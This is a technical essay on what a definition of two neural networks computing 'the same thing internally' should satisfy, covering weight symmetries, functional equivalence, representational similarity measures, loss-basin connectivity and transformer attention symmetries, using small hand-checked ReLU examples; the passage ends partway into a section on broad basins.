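# What a definition of "two neural networks doing the same thing internally" should satisfy

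## The question, and how a requirement rules out a definition

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic steps. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a number called its bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. The numbers that the units produce on a given input are the activations, and a layer's activations over many inputs make up its representation.

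Two networks can give the same outputs but reach them by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the textbook example of mergesort and quicksort, which both sort a list but use different methods. We can compare sorting programs by reading their code, but for trained networks we have only parameters and activations, and it is much less obvious what "the same method" should mean. Researchers have proposed many definitions, as well as requirements that a definition should meet. A requirement can rule out a definition with a single pair of networks on which the definition gives the wrong answer.

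### Same outputs, different insides

Here are four networks small enough to check by hand. Each takes a number x, has two hidden ReLU units, and is supposed to compute the absolute value |x|.

- A: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- B: ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x)
- C: ½ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x)
- D: 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10

In A, one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. B is A with its units swapped. C is A with the first unit's incoming weight doubled and its outgoing weight halved, which leaves the output unchanged because ReLU(2x) = 2ReLU(x).

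D differs in having no unit that responds only to negative inputs. For x ≥ −10, ReLU(x + 10) is x + 10, so D computes 2ReLU(x) − x. For x = 4 that is 8 − 4 = 4, and for x = −4 it is 0 + 4 = 4. Below −10, both of D's hidden units are off and its output stays at 10, so at x = −20, A gives 20 and D gives 10. Anyone who tested the four networks only on inputs between −10 and 10 would find no difference in their outputs.

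*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar example with trained networks. It compares two networks that learned the same elliptical boundary, both with an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden neuron defines a line in the plane, and the lines for neurons with the same index differ in position and orientation between the two networks. By itself, this is weak evidence that the networks use different methods, because reordering the neurons in one network would also produce the mismatch.

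Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give a much stronger result for a simpler network, with two layers of weights and no ReLU. The network computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and h = W₁x is the hidden representation. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the output doesn't change, because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but the hidden representation becomes Qh. The full set of solutions is often larger than these replacements produce, since the hidden layer can also carry information about the input that the task doesn't need. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden representations form an elephant. They also proved that the same hidden representations can support different functions.

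Networks with equal outputs can in principle have very different internals, but that doesn't mean we should expect this in practice, because further conditions on the network can rule out much of the variation. Among the solutions with the smallest possible weights, the hidden representation is unique up to rotation and reflection. Networks that withstand noise in their parameters also have to use representations that reflect the task.

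### Why interpretability needs a definition

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned into a form people can understand. This takes too many resources on large models, so Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest interpreting a small model and applying the explanation to a large one. That is valid only if the two models work in the same way. Researchers face the same question when they extract part of a network, or replace it with a simpler one, and want to know whether the new part does what the old one did. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, call that check a prerequisite for breaking models into meaningful parts.

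In a note he labels very preliminary, Olah shows how a replacement can go wrong. He trained a transcoder (a substitute that learns to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own units active) on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. On ordinary data, the transcoder found almost exactly the two ReLU units per input that network A has. When he made one data point recur in about 5% of the training data, the transcoder gained an extra unit that fires on that point and contributes the right answer for it. The transcoder had in effect memorized the point, which the original layer does not treat specially. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model of Boolean logic, where a transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matched the behaviour. In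 both cases, a researcher who compared only outputs on the data at hand would have accepted the replacement.

### Relations and scores

The natural way to define sameness is as an equivalence relation, which either holds or doesn't for each pair of networks and satisfies three rules. Every network is the same as itself (reflexivity). If A is the same as B, then B is the same as A (symmetry). If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C (transitivity).

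One way to get such a relation is to choose a set of transformations that shouldn't matter and count two representations as the same if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), X and Y are equivalent if X = YT for some allowed linear transformation T. Not every set of transformations produces such a relation. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) lists the conditions that make the set a group in the mathematical sense, and these match the three rules. The set includes the transformation that does nothing, which gives reflexivity. It includes the inverse of each member, which gives symmetry. Applying one member after another always yields a member, which gives transitivity.

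Outside such constructions, transitivity is the rule that is hard to satisfy. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no equivalence relation captures the intuitive notion of "the same algorithm". One of their examples is a pair of programs that descend a binary tree with 63 branching points. One program looks up only the six values it needs on the way down, while the other looks up all 63 at the start. One can reasonably regard these as different algorithms. But a series of programs connects them, each looking up one more value at the start than the one before, and the difference between neighbours is trivial bookkeeping. If every neighbouring pair counts as the same algorithm, then by transitivity the first and last programs do too.

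A similarity measure gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. It can also be combined with a definition of equivalence. In the shape-metric approach, the distance between two representations is the mismatch that remains after the best allowed transformation, so it is zero exactly when they are equivalent. Many scores in use are less orderly. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty measures for representations, and a few aren't symmetric. For example, how well a linear regression predicts layer Y from layer X can differ from how well it predicts X from Y. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike.

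### From fine to coarse

A definition is finer than another if it distinguishes every pair of networks that the other distinguishes, as well as some pairs that the other, coarser definition treats as the same.

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places every reasonable definition of "algorithm" between the view that no two programs are the same and the view that two programs are the same whenever they compute the same function. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, gives reasons for rejecting both views. Adding a comment to a program changes its text but surely not its algorithm. A fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links that connects all the points of a network) computes the same function as a brute-force search, but nobody wants to call them the same algorithm.

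For networks, the four examples fall into place along a chain:

1. *Identical parameters.* A is the same as nothing but itself.
2. *Identical parameters up to reordering neurons and rescaling their weights.* B and C join A.
3. *Functional equivalence*, meaning equal outputs on every possible input. None of the other three joins here, but a network with three hidden units does: 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 1. This is D's method without D's limit at −10. It gives 10 − 6 + 0 + 1 = 5 at x = 5, and 0 − 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 at x = −5.
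4. *Equal outputs on a data set*, here the inputs from −10 to 10. D joins.

Some pairs of definitions cannot be ordered from finer to coarser. If we keep A's hidden layer but flip the sign of the second outgoing weight, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, instead of |x|. This network is identical to A under a definition that compares hidden activations, but different under one that compares outputs. The reverse is true of the three-unit network, so neither kind of definition is finer than the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but there "functional" refers to the tasks a representation could be used for. The same hidden layer could be used to compute either |x| or x.

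### Invariance against discrimination

A requirement can rule out a definition for being too fine or too coarse. An invariance requirement specifies a change to a network that must never alter the verdict. The standard example is reordering the neurons in a layer, since their numbering is arbitrary. If the change does alter a definition's verdict, that definition is too fine. A discrimination requirement specifies pairs of networks that must come out different, which rules out definitions too coarse to separate them.

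This makes it possible to rule out definitions without knowing the right one. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) does this for simple programs. It defines one relation that captures "the same algorithm" reasonably well, and a second, coarser relation that serves as a bound. Any relation that captures "the same algorithm" better than the first must be finer than the second. Requirements can also conflict. If a series of changes that must not matter turns one network into another, but the two networks must count as different, then no equivalence relation can meet both requirements, as happens with the tree programs.

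The table applies five candidate definitions to the four networks, with A as the point of comparison.

| Candidate definition | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the weights | 0 | 0.9 | no score (D has biases) |
| Equal outputs on [−10, 10] | same | same | same |
| Functional equivalence | same | same | different |
| Equal activations up to reordering and per-neuron scaling | same | same | different |
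| Equal activations up to an invertible linear map plus a shift, on [−10, 10] | same | same | same |

The **cosine of the weights** is the cosine of the angle between two networks' weights, with each network's weights written as one list. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With the incoming weights first, A is (1, −1, 1, 1), B is (−1, 1, 1, 1) and C is (2, −1, ½, 1). The products of A's and B's entries add up to −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0. For A and C the sum is 2 + 1 + ½ + 1 = 4.5, and dividing by the lists' lengths, 2 and 2.5, gives 0.9. B and C, which also compute the same function, have a cosine of −0.3.

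Scores like these are hard to defend. The network that computes x has the list (1, −1, 1, −1) and scores 0.5 against A, so the cosine ranks a network with a different function above B, which is A with its units in another order. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight in A by k and dividing its outgoing weight by k leaves the function unchanged, but the rescaled network's score against A is ½ + 1/(k + 1/k), which falls towards ½ as k grows.

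Setting a threshold doesn't help either, because the resulting definition isn't transitive. Suppose a score of 0.9 or more counts as the same. Doubling C's first incoming weight again, to 4, and setting the outgoing weight to ¼ gives a new network that scores 0.95 against C. C scores 0.9 against A, but the new network scores only 0.74 against A. Invariance to reordering and invariance to rescaling each rule out this candidate.

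The candidate definition "equal outputs on [−10, 10]" passes every invariance test in the table but fails on discrimination because it doesn't distinguish D from A. Functional equivalence does distinguish them, but it counts the three-unit network as the same as A because it compares only outputs.

**An invertible linear map plus a shift.** Here the failure is less obvious, because this candidate does look at the hidden layer. Write a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x) for A's activations. Between −10 and 10, D's activations are ReLU(x), which is a₁, and x + 10, which is a₁ − a₂ + 10 (since x = a₁ − a₂). So D's hidden layer is A's hidden layer after a linear map and a shift of 10 in the second coordinate, and one can undo both. Without the shift the two would come apart, because at x = 0 A's activations are both zero and no linear map turns a pair of zeros into (0, 10). Below −10 they come apart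 even with the shift. A fairly small change in what the definition ignores, or in the range of inputs, thus reverses the verdict on D. (Whether a measure should ignore every invertible linear map is a dispute of its own, and popular measures such as centred kernel alignment do not.)

**Reordering and per-neuron scaling** gets all three pairs right, if B and C should count as the same as A and D should not. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives this choice of transformations a mathematical basis by working out which linear maps pass through an activation function such as ReLU. But the candidate ignores the outgoing weights, so it counts the network that computes x as the same as A unless a condition on outputs is added. It may also be too fine. If A's first unit is split into two identical units, each with half the outgoing weight, the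 network becomes ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Hardly anyone would say the method has changed, but the candidate counts the two networks as different because three units can't be matched one-to-one with two.

The verdicts about invariance are more certain than those about discrimination. A and B almost indisputably differ only in labelling. It is a judgement that D uses a different method from A, and someone could reply that "twice the positive part, minus x" is A's sum rearranged. Blass and colleagues discuss a very similar case. Euclid found greatest common divisors by repeated subtraction, while the modern version uses division with remainder. The modern version takes fewer steps and needs a processor that can divide, yet nearly everyone calls both the Euclidean algorithm. Blass and colleagues conclude that different purposes yield different notions of sameness. For networks, a researcher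 who wants to predict behaviour below −10 has a strong reason to distinguish A from D, and one who only uses inputs near zero has less reason to.

Even an invariance that seems beyond dispute may suit only some layers. Klabunde and colleagues note that ignoring the order of neurons makes sense when comparing hidden layers but not when comparing outputs. Each unit in a classifier's output layer stands for a fixed class, so a measure that ignored order would count two networks as equivalent when one is certain that every picture shows a cat and the other that every picture shows a dog.

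### Practical requirements

A definition can be neither too fine nor too coarse and still be useless because nobody can apply it. Practical requirements can therefore rule out definitions at any level of fineness.

One requirement is testability. Equality of outputs on a data set is easy to test by running both networks and comparing the results. Functional equivalence covers every possible input, so no finite set of tests can confirm it. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on a set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences. With D, the difference begins just below −10, so a test set that stops at −10 will miss it.

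Another requirement is that the definition be computable. Yanofsky points out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. (For ReLU networks of fixed size, which have finitely many linear pieces, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed, not impossibility.) Doubrovinski proposes a distance between programs as a middle way between same text and same function. He considers chains of rewriting rules that lead from one program to the other, where each rule must preserve the function of *every* program it could apply to, and defines the distance as the complexity of the most complex rule in the best chain. Up to a constant, this distance doesn't depend on the choice of programming language, and swapping one subroutine for another moves the whole program by no more than the distance between the subroutines. But Doubrovinski states a theorem that,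 for any function with infinitely many valid inputs, no procedure can estimate the distance even roughly, including a procedure with access to an oracle for the halting problem (the question of whether a given program ever stops).

To be general, a definition must apply to more than a few hand-picked pairs of networks. The cosine of the weights needs two lists with the same entries, but D has two biases with no corresponding entries in the lists for A, B and C. Filling the gaps with zeros would give A and D a score of about 0.03, mostly because D happens to contain two tens. One-to-one matching of neurons needs layers of equal width, as do several measures in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. The small and large models between which Sun and Toneva hope to transfer explanations have layers of different widths.

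## Reordering neurons and rescaling weights

Networks B and C from the opening example differ from A only in the order of their neurons and the scale of their weights. Researchers broadly agree that neither change should affect whether two networks count as doing the same thing internally. Both changes have a simple matrix form, so we can ask whether any other change to the parameters leaves the function unchanged.

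A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and then y = W₂h + b₂. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so Pz reorders the entries of z. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ reorders the hidden neurons. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so ReLU(Pz) = P ReLU(z) and the hidden layer becomes Ph. The output is then W₂PᵀPh + b₂, which equals y because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

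Rescaling works the same way with a diagonal matrix M that has positive entries. W₁ becomes MW₁, b₁ becomes Mb₁ and W₂ becomes W₂M⁻¹. Since ReLU(Mz) = M ReLU(z), the factors cancel in the next layer. For network C, M has 2 and 1 on its diagonal.

A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. Each layer can be reordered independently, so a network with three such layers has about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ orderings. Rescaling adds a free choice of positive number for each hidden neuron, so there are infinitely many equivalent parameter settings.

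With ReLU, the factors have to be positive, although any non-zero factor would cancel in a network with no activation function. If we multiply the incoming and outgoing weights of A's first unit by −1, the network computes −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x), which is zero for every x. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). But doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones does change it, because tanh(2z) isn't 2tanh(z).

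### Deriving the allowed changes from the activation function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general method in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They look for invertible linear maps T that, applied just before the activation function σ, have the same effect as some invertible linear map U applied just after it, so that σ(Tz) = Uσ(z) for every z. The maps T form a group, which they call the intertwiner group of σ. The next layer can undo U, so each T in the group gives a change of parameters that preserves the network's function.

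| Activation function | Allowed linear changes to a layer |
|---|---|
| none (σ(z) = z) | any invertible map |
| ReLU, LeakyReLU | reordering and positive rescaling |
| sigmoid, GeLU | reordering only |
| Gaussian bump | reordering and sign flips |
| power zᵈ | reordering and any non-zero rescaling |

Invariance to rescaling is therefore a requirement for ReLU networks but not for networks in general. With GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, a rescaled neuron computes something different. The method also covers only linear maps, so the table's sigmoid row omits sign flips. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), one can flip the signs of a sigmoid unit's incoming and outgoing weights and correct the next layer's bias without changing the network's function.

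The result bears on an old dispute about whether single neurons mean anything. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a set of research notes, takes the sceptical side. It argues that if a network has exact equivalents in which no single unit represents a given face, then a unit that does represent it is a matter of luck. Godfrey and colleagues show that ReLU's group singles out the axes of the individual neurons, since its members only permute and stretch those axes. They also tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. A random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did, as expected if the later layers can undo a reordering and rescaling but not a rotation. The sceptical argument needs equivalent networks whose neurons are mixtures of the original ones, and a hidden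 ReLU layer doesn't generally have them.

### Whether other changes preserve the function

An intertwiner group contains changes that work for every network with a given design. A particular pair of networks could still compute the same function for some other reason. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann settled the matter in 1992. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result for networks of the form

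f(x) = d + a₁tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕtanh(bₕx + cₕ).

Such a network is reducible if it meets any of these conditions:

- some unit has an outgoing weight a of zero;
- some unit has an incoming weight b of zero, so it only adds a constant;
- two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias;
- two units have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

In all of these cases, a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function, and Sussmann proved that these are the only such cases. He also proved that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if reordering and sign flips turn one into the other. A function that needs two hidden units therefore has exactly eight parameter settings in a two-unit network, because there are two orderings and, for each, four choices of sign.

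If two irreducible networks of this kind agree on every input, they have the same hidden units apart from order and sign, so they must compute their outputs by the same method. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterized the equivalent weights of one-hidden-layer networks for a much wider range of activation functions. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the tanh result to many layers, provided that the biases are non-zero and differ in absolute value within a layer, and that the weights are non-zero and are not in certain simple ratios to one another. Nearly all networks meet these conditions.

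Results for ReLU networks took longer. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, where some unit switches on or off. With two inputs, a unit in the first hidden layer folds the function along a straight line, while a unit in the second layer folds it along a line that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer fold. The position of a fold determines a first-layer unit's weights and bias up to scale. It is therefore sometimes possible to work out the parameters from the function alone, one layer at a time, by looking at its folds.

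Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used this to prove that every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two units in each hidden layer and a single output, has a network whose function determines its parameters up to reordering and rescaling, excluding some degenerate alternatives. This one example shows that no other kind of change preserves the function of *every* network of that architecture, because it would have to preserve the function of this network too. The theorem doesn't establish how many other networks have this property.

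Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, took up that question. A hidden symmetry is a change to the parameters that preserves the function and isn't a reordering or rescaling. When no layer is narrower than the input, they proved, a randomly chosen network has a non-zero chance of having no hidden symmetries. The chance of having some is also non-zero, and they describe four ways in which this happens:

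- A neuron may never switch on, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be on at the same time, which makes the weight between them irrelevant.
- A later layer may flatten out distinctions that earlier layers made.
- The activations reaching a neuron may all lie in a flat subspace, and its weights can then vary in directions that the activations never explore.

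As an example of the second mechanism, suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(ReLU(−x) − w·ReLU(x)) with w positive. For negative x the term with w is zero, and for positive x the unit is off. Networks with w = 3 and w = 300 therefore have the same activations in every unit on every input, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. They would count as different under a definition that required equal parameters up to those two changes, which seems too strict. They behave differently only under intervention. For example, if x is −5 and we force the unit ReLU(x) to 1, the second-layer unit gives 2 when w = 3 and 0 when w = 300.

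Grigsby and colleagues also estimated how common hidden symmetries are. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 random parameter settings and counted the independent ways that small changes to the parameters alter the function. A network with the maximum possible count probably has no hidden symmetries. In one set of tests, the input and hidden layers all had the same width.

| Width | Share at the maximum, depth 4 | Share at the maximum, depth 6 |
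|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The method can underestimate the count but not overestimate it, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Widening the hidden layers while keeping the input at five numbers slightly lowered the share. All of these networks were untrained, and training could raise or lower the figures. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) had already shown that the amount of redundancy varies from one region of parameter space to another.

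The most general result so far is in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), which proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of networks without hidden symmetries. In such architectures, the number of independent ways to vary the function is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the function. Some networks reach that maximum. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters and up to 10 independent ways to vary its function.

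Grillo and Montúfar also constructed regions of parameter space where networks need all their neurons, but their parameters can still change continuously without affecting the function. In Sussmann's tanh networks, all redundancy beyond the order and sign of neurons comes from spare neurons, but in deep ReLU networks, deleting every spare neuron would not guarantee that equal functions have equal parameters.

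Farrugia-Roberts argues that training may favour reducible networks because they are simple, even though a tanh network with random parameters has zero probability of being reducible. He gives a procedure for handling them, which merges or zeroes out redundant units, flips signs until the remaining incoming weights are positive, and sorts the units. Two networks with the same number of hidden units compute the same function exactly when the procedure gives the same result for both. If the split neuron from the opening example were a tanh unit, the procedure would merge its two halves.

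These theorems all concern networks whose outputs are exactly equal, either on all inputs or at least on a continuous region of inputs. Two trained networks usually agree only approximately, on a finite data set. Phuong and Lampert treat whether nearly equal functions require nearly equal parameters as a separate problem, so their theorem doesn't imply that two classifiers with 99% agreement share a method.

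### Transformers allow more changes

Most large language models are transformers, and their attention layers allow output-preserving weight changes that an ordinary hidden layer does not. An attention head turns the vector at each position in the text into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value the head passes on. If the rows of X are the input vectors, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key weight matrices, the scores depend on XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_QS and W_K with W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix S, leaves this product unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes component by component.

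No activation function acts on the separate entries of a query, so the query has no preferred set of axes. The same argument applies to the values and the matrix that multiplies them. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, for grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and value, these changes of coordinates give all the functionally equivalent parameters if the matrices have full rank and the heads have distinct attention matrices. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) restricts S to rotations and considers their role in fusing several trained transformers into one.

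Rotary position embedding, which many models use, removes some of this freedom. It turns pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the position in the text, so a rotation of the queries and keys must commute with all of those turns. *GaugeQuant* (2026) derives that only independent rotations within each pair remain. In a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free angles from 8,128 to 64. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), one can still multiply a head's queries by a positive number and divide its keys by the same number, and the position embedding doesn't affect the symmetry of values and outputs.

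Which changes preserve a model's function also depends on its normalization. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how, with RMSNorm normalization, one can rotate the entire residual stream without changing the model's function, provided that every matrix that reads from or writes to it uses the same rotation. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that not every change of basis preserves the function of a full block with LayerNorm, biases and element-wise activation functions.

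So the harmless changes have to be worked out separately for each part of each architecture. Matching neurons one-to-one is reasonable in a transformer's hidden GeLU layers, but the tenth coordinate of a value vector has no meaning independent of the choice of coordinates. Gradient-based comparisons have a similar problem. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that multiplying the query weights and dividing the key weights by the same number makes one gradient larger and the other smaller, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even though the function stays the same.

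### The same after the best reordering

Suppose we define two networks as the same if their parameters match after the best reordering. Separately trained networks essentially never match exactly, so the definition needs some tolerance. A popular approach is to reorder one network to fit the other as closely as possible and then test mixtures of their parameters. The loss barrier between networks with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

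loss(tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂) − [t·loss(θ₁) + (1 − t)·loss(θ₂)].

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly connected.

Networks A and B show why the reordering has to come first. Both compute |x|, but halfway between them both incoming weights are (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the mixture outputs zero for every input. Swapping B's units makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier.

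Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the same happens between networks that start from different random parameters and learn the same data with the same training procedure. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) recounts the early evidence. Entezari's team shuffled the neurons of a single trained network and found that the barriers between the shuffled copies had a similar distribution to those between independently trained networks. This is what one would expect if independently trained networks differed only in the order of their neurons, but it doesn't prove that they do.

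In 2022, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa followed with *Git Re-Basin*, which gave algorithms for finding good reorderings and claimed that, after reordering, loss landscapes contain nearly a single basin. In one test, they trained two image classifiers on separate parts of a data set, reordered the neurons of one to match the other, and merged them. The merged model did much better than one merged without reordering, but worse than combining the two models' outputs, which in turn did worse than a single model trained on all the data.

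Sharma and colleagues pointed out that people had been running together different claims:

- *Weak* linear connectivity: for every pair of networks in a set, some reordering connects the two. Each pair may need a different one.
- *Strong* linear connectivity: one can fix a single reordering of each network so that all the pairs are connected at once.

The difference matters for a definition of sameness because, if only weak connectivity holds, three networks can pass every pairwise test without having a consistent answer to which neurons play the same role. Suppose the best reorderings match neuron 3 of the first network to neuron 7 of the second, and neuron 7 of the second to neuron 2 of the third. The direct comparison may still match neuron 3 of the first network to neuron 5 of the third, instead of neuron 2.

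Sharma and colleagues found that the existing experiments supported only the weak claim, mostly for sufficiently wide networks, with little evidence for narrow or deep ones. Their own experiments add an intermediate result, that a single reordering can align two networks throughout training and not just at the end. The same reordering also works as researchers prune both networks, deleting their smallest weights in stages. Researchers can also use it to transfer the choice of which weights to keep from one network to the other, which can then train in pruned form to the accuracy of the original dense network. This is good evidence that the matching reflects the neurons' roles, because a coincidence in the final weights would not explain these results.

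To test the strong claim, they used triplets of networks. Aligning two networks to an unrelated third lowered the barrier between the two, and the effect grew with width. They therefore conjecture that strong connectivity is possible in sufficiently wide networks.

Even so, linear connectivity after reordering is a poor definition, partly because it isn't invariant to rescaling. Suppose we multiply the incoming weight of A's first unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Averaging the new weights with A's gives that unit an incoming weight of 5.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.55. The averaged network outputs about 3 times x for positive inputs, so there is a high barrier between two versions of the same network. Bringing all neurons to a standard scale first could fix this. Transitivity would be harder to restore, because the tolerance can break it just as a threshold on the cosine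 did.

The test is also one-sided, because a low barrier can establish that two networks are connected, but a high one may just mean that the search for a reordering was poor. Finding the best match between two sets of weights is computationally hard, and the usual algorithms only approximate it. Sharma and colleagues therefore do not treat a failed search as evidence that no suitable reordering exists.

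Stitching tests more directly whether neurons in separately trained networks correspond. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small map, and measure how much accuracy the combined network loses. Godfrey and colleagues allowed the map only to reorder and rescale channels, and tried 32 pairs of small image classifiers with an accuracy of about 91%. At most layers, the stitched networks lost less than about 10% in accuracy. An unrestricted linear map did significantly better, which means the networks represent some of the same information in mixtures of neurons that no one-to-one matching can capture. This evidence suggests that these networks are nearly, but not exactly, the same up to reordering and rescaling.

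### The same basin

A looser proposal is to call two networks the same if they lie in the same basin, a region of parameter space where the loss stays low. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana and colleagues define two models as having similar mechanisms if the same changes in the input leave both unaffected. They argue that if no straight low-loss path connects two models, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture, the models use different mechanisms.

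The converse is false. Suppose a hidden layer has one unit that is 1 for squares and another that is 1 for red things, and the training data contain only red squares and blue circles. One network outputs the value of the square unit, and another outputs the value of the red unit. Both classify all the data perfectly, and so does every mixture of the two, because the units agree on these data. The networks therefore share a basin with no barrier between them. But they classify a blue square differently, because one responds to shape and the other to colour.

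More varied data won't always separate them. For example, a network with four hidden units ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) uses A's method if its outgoing weights are (1, 1, 0, 0) and it has no output bias. With outgoing weights (2, 0, −1, 1) and an output bias of 1, it uses the method of the three-unit network from the opening example. Both versions compute |x| for every x, and so does every mixture of the two, so no data set could produce a barrier between them.

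Both examples depend on the output layer. If two networks share their hidden layers, then under the usual loss functions a mixture of their output weights can't do worse than the worse of the two. The two |x| networks also have identical hidden activations, so a definition that ignored what the output layer uses would count them as the same, but it would also count the shape and colour networks as the same.

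Allowing curved or bent paths makes the definition coarser still. Farrugia-Roberts proves that, for a reducible tanh network with one hidden layer, any two parameter settings with the same function are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function doesn't change. This is possible because a spare unit can take over another unit's weights, which frees that unit to take over a third's, and so on until two units have swapped places. If at least half the units are redundant, seven segments are always enough. A definition based on bent low-loss paths therefore can't distinguish between any two of these reducible networks that have the same function.

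### Which candidates the two invariances eliminate

Besides the cosine of the weights, invariance to reordering eliminates the distance between two lists of parameters and any comparison of neuron 5 in one network with neuron 5 in another. For ReLU networks, invariance to rescaling eliminates some candidates that are unaffected by reordering, such as matching neurons by the size of their weights or activations. Rescaling by a factor of 1,000 can make any neuron's activations the largest in its layer. Taken strictly, invariance to rescaling also eliminates measures, such as centred kernel alignment, that are unaffected by rotations but change when one neuron's activations grow relative to the others.

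Several very different definitions pass both tests. One matches neurons by the correlation of their activations, which stays the same when a neuron's activations are multiplied by a positive number. Functional equivalence also passes, as does the definition that ignores every invertible linear map plus a shift, but these two disagree about network D. The tests can't settle that disagreement because neither reordering nor rescaling turns A into D. They also don't determine how to treat split neurons and layers of different widths.

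## A 2022 research sprint and the idea of coordinate freedom

Because of cases like network D, a definition must satisfy more than those two invariances. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth put the question of sameness, among others, to teams at a short research sprint within SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He wanted a definition that would support an argument about training, and he set three requirements for it. He also proposed a much stronger invariance, under which a layer's coordinates shouldn't matter at all.

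### The argument about broad basins

A network that fits its training data has to store the relevant information in its parameters. If it compresses that information, it needs fewer parameters to store it, and the rest can vary without increasing the loss. More parameter settings therefore produce a compressed representation than an uncompressed one, so training is more likely to find one of them. These settings form a broad basin in the loss landscape.

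A network that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and must output 1 when both inputs are 1 has squared error (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². This error is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the data determine the sum of the two parameters but not their difference.

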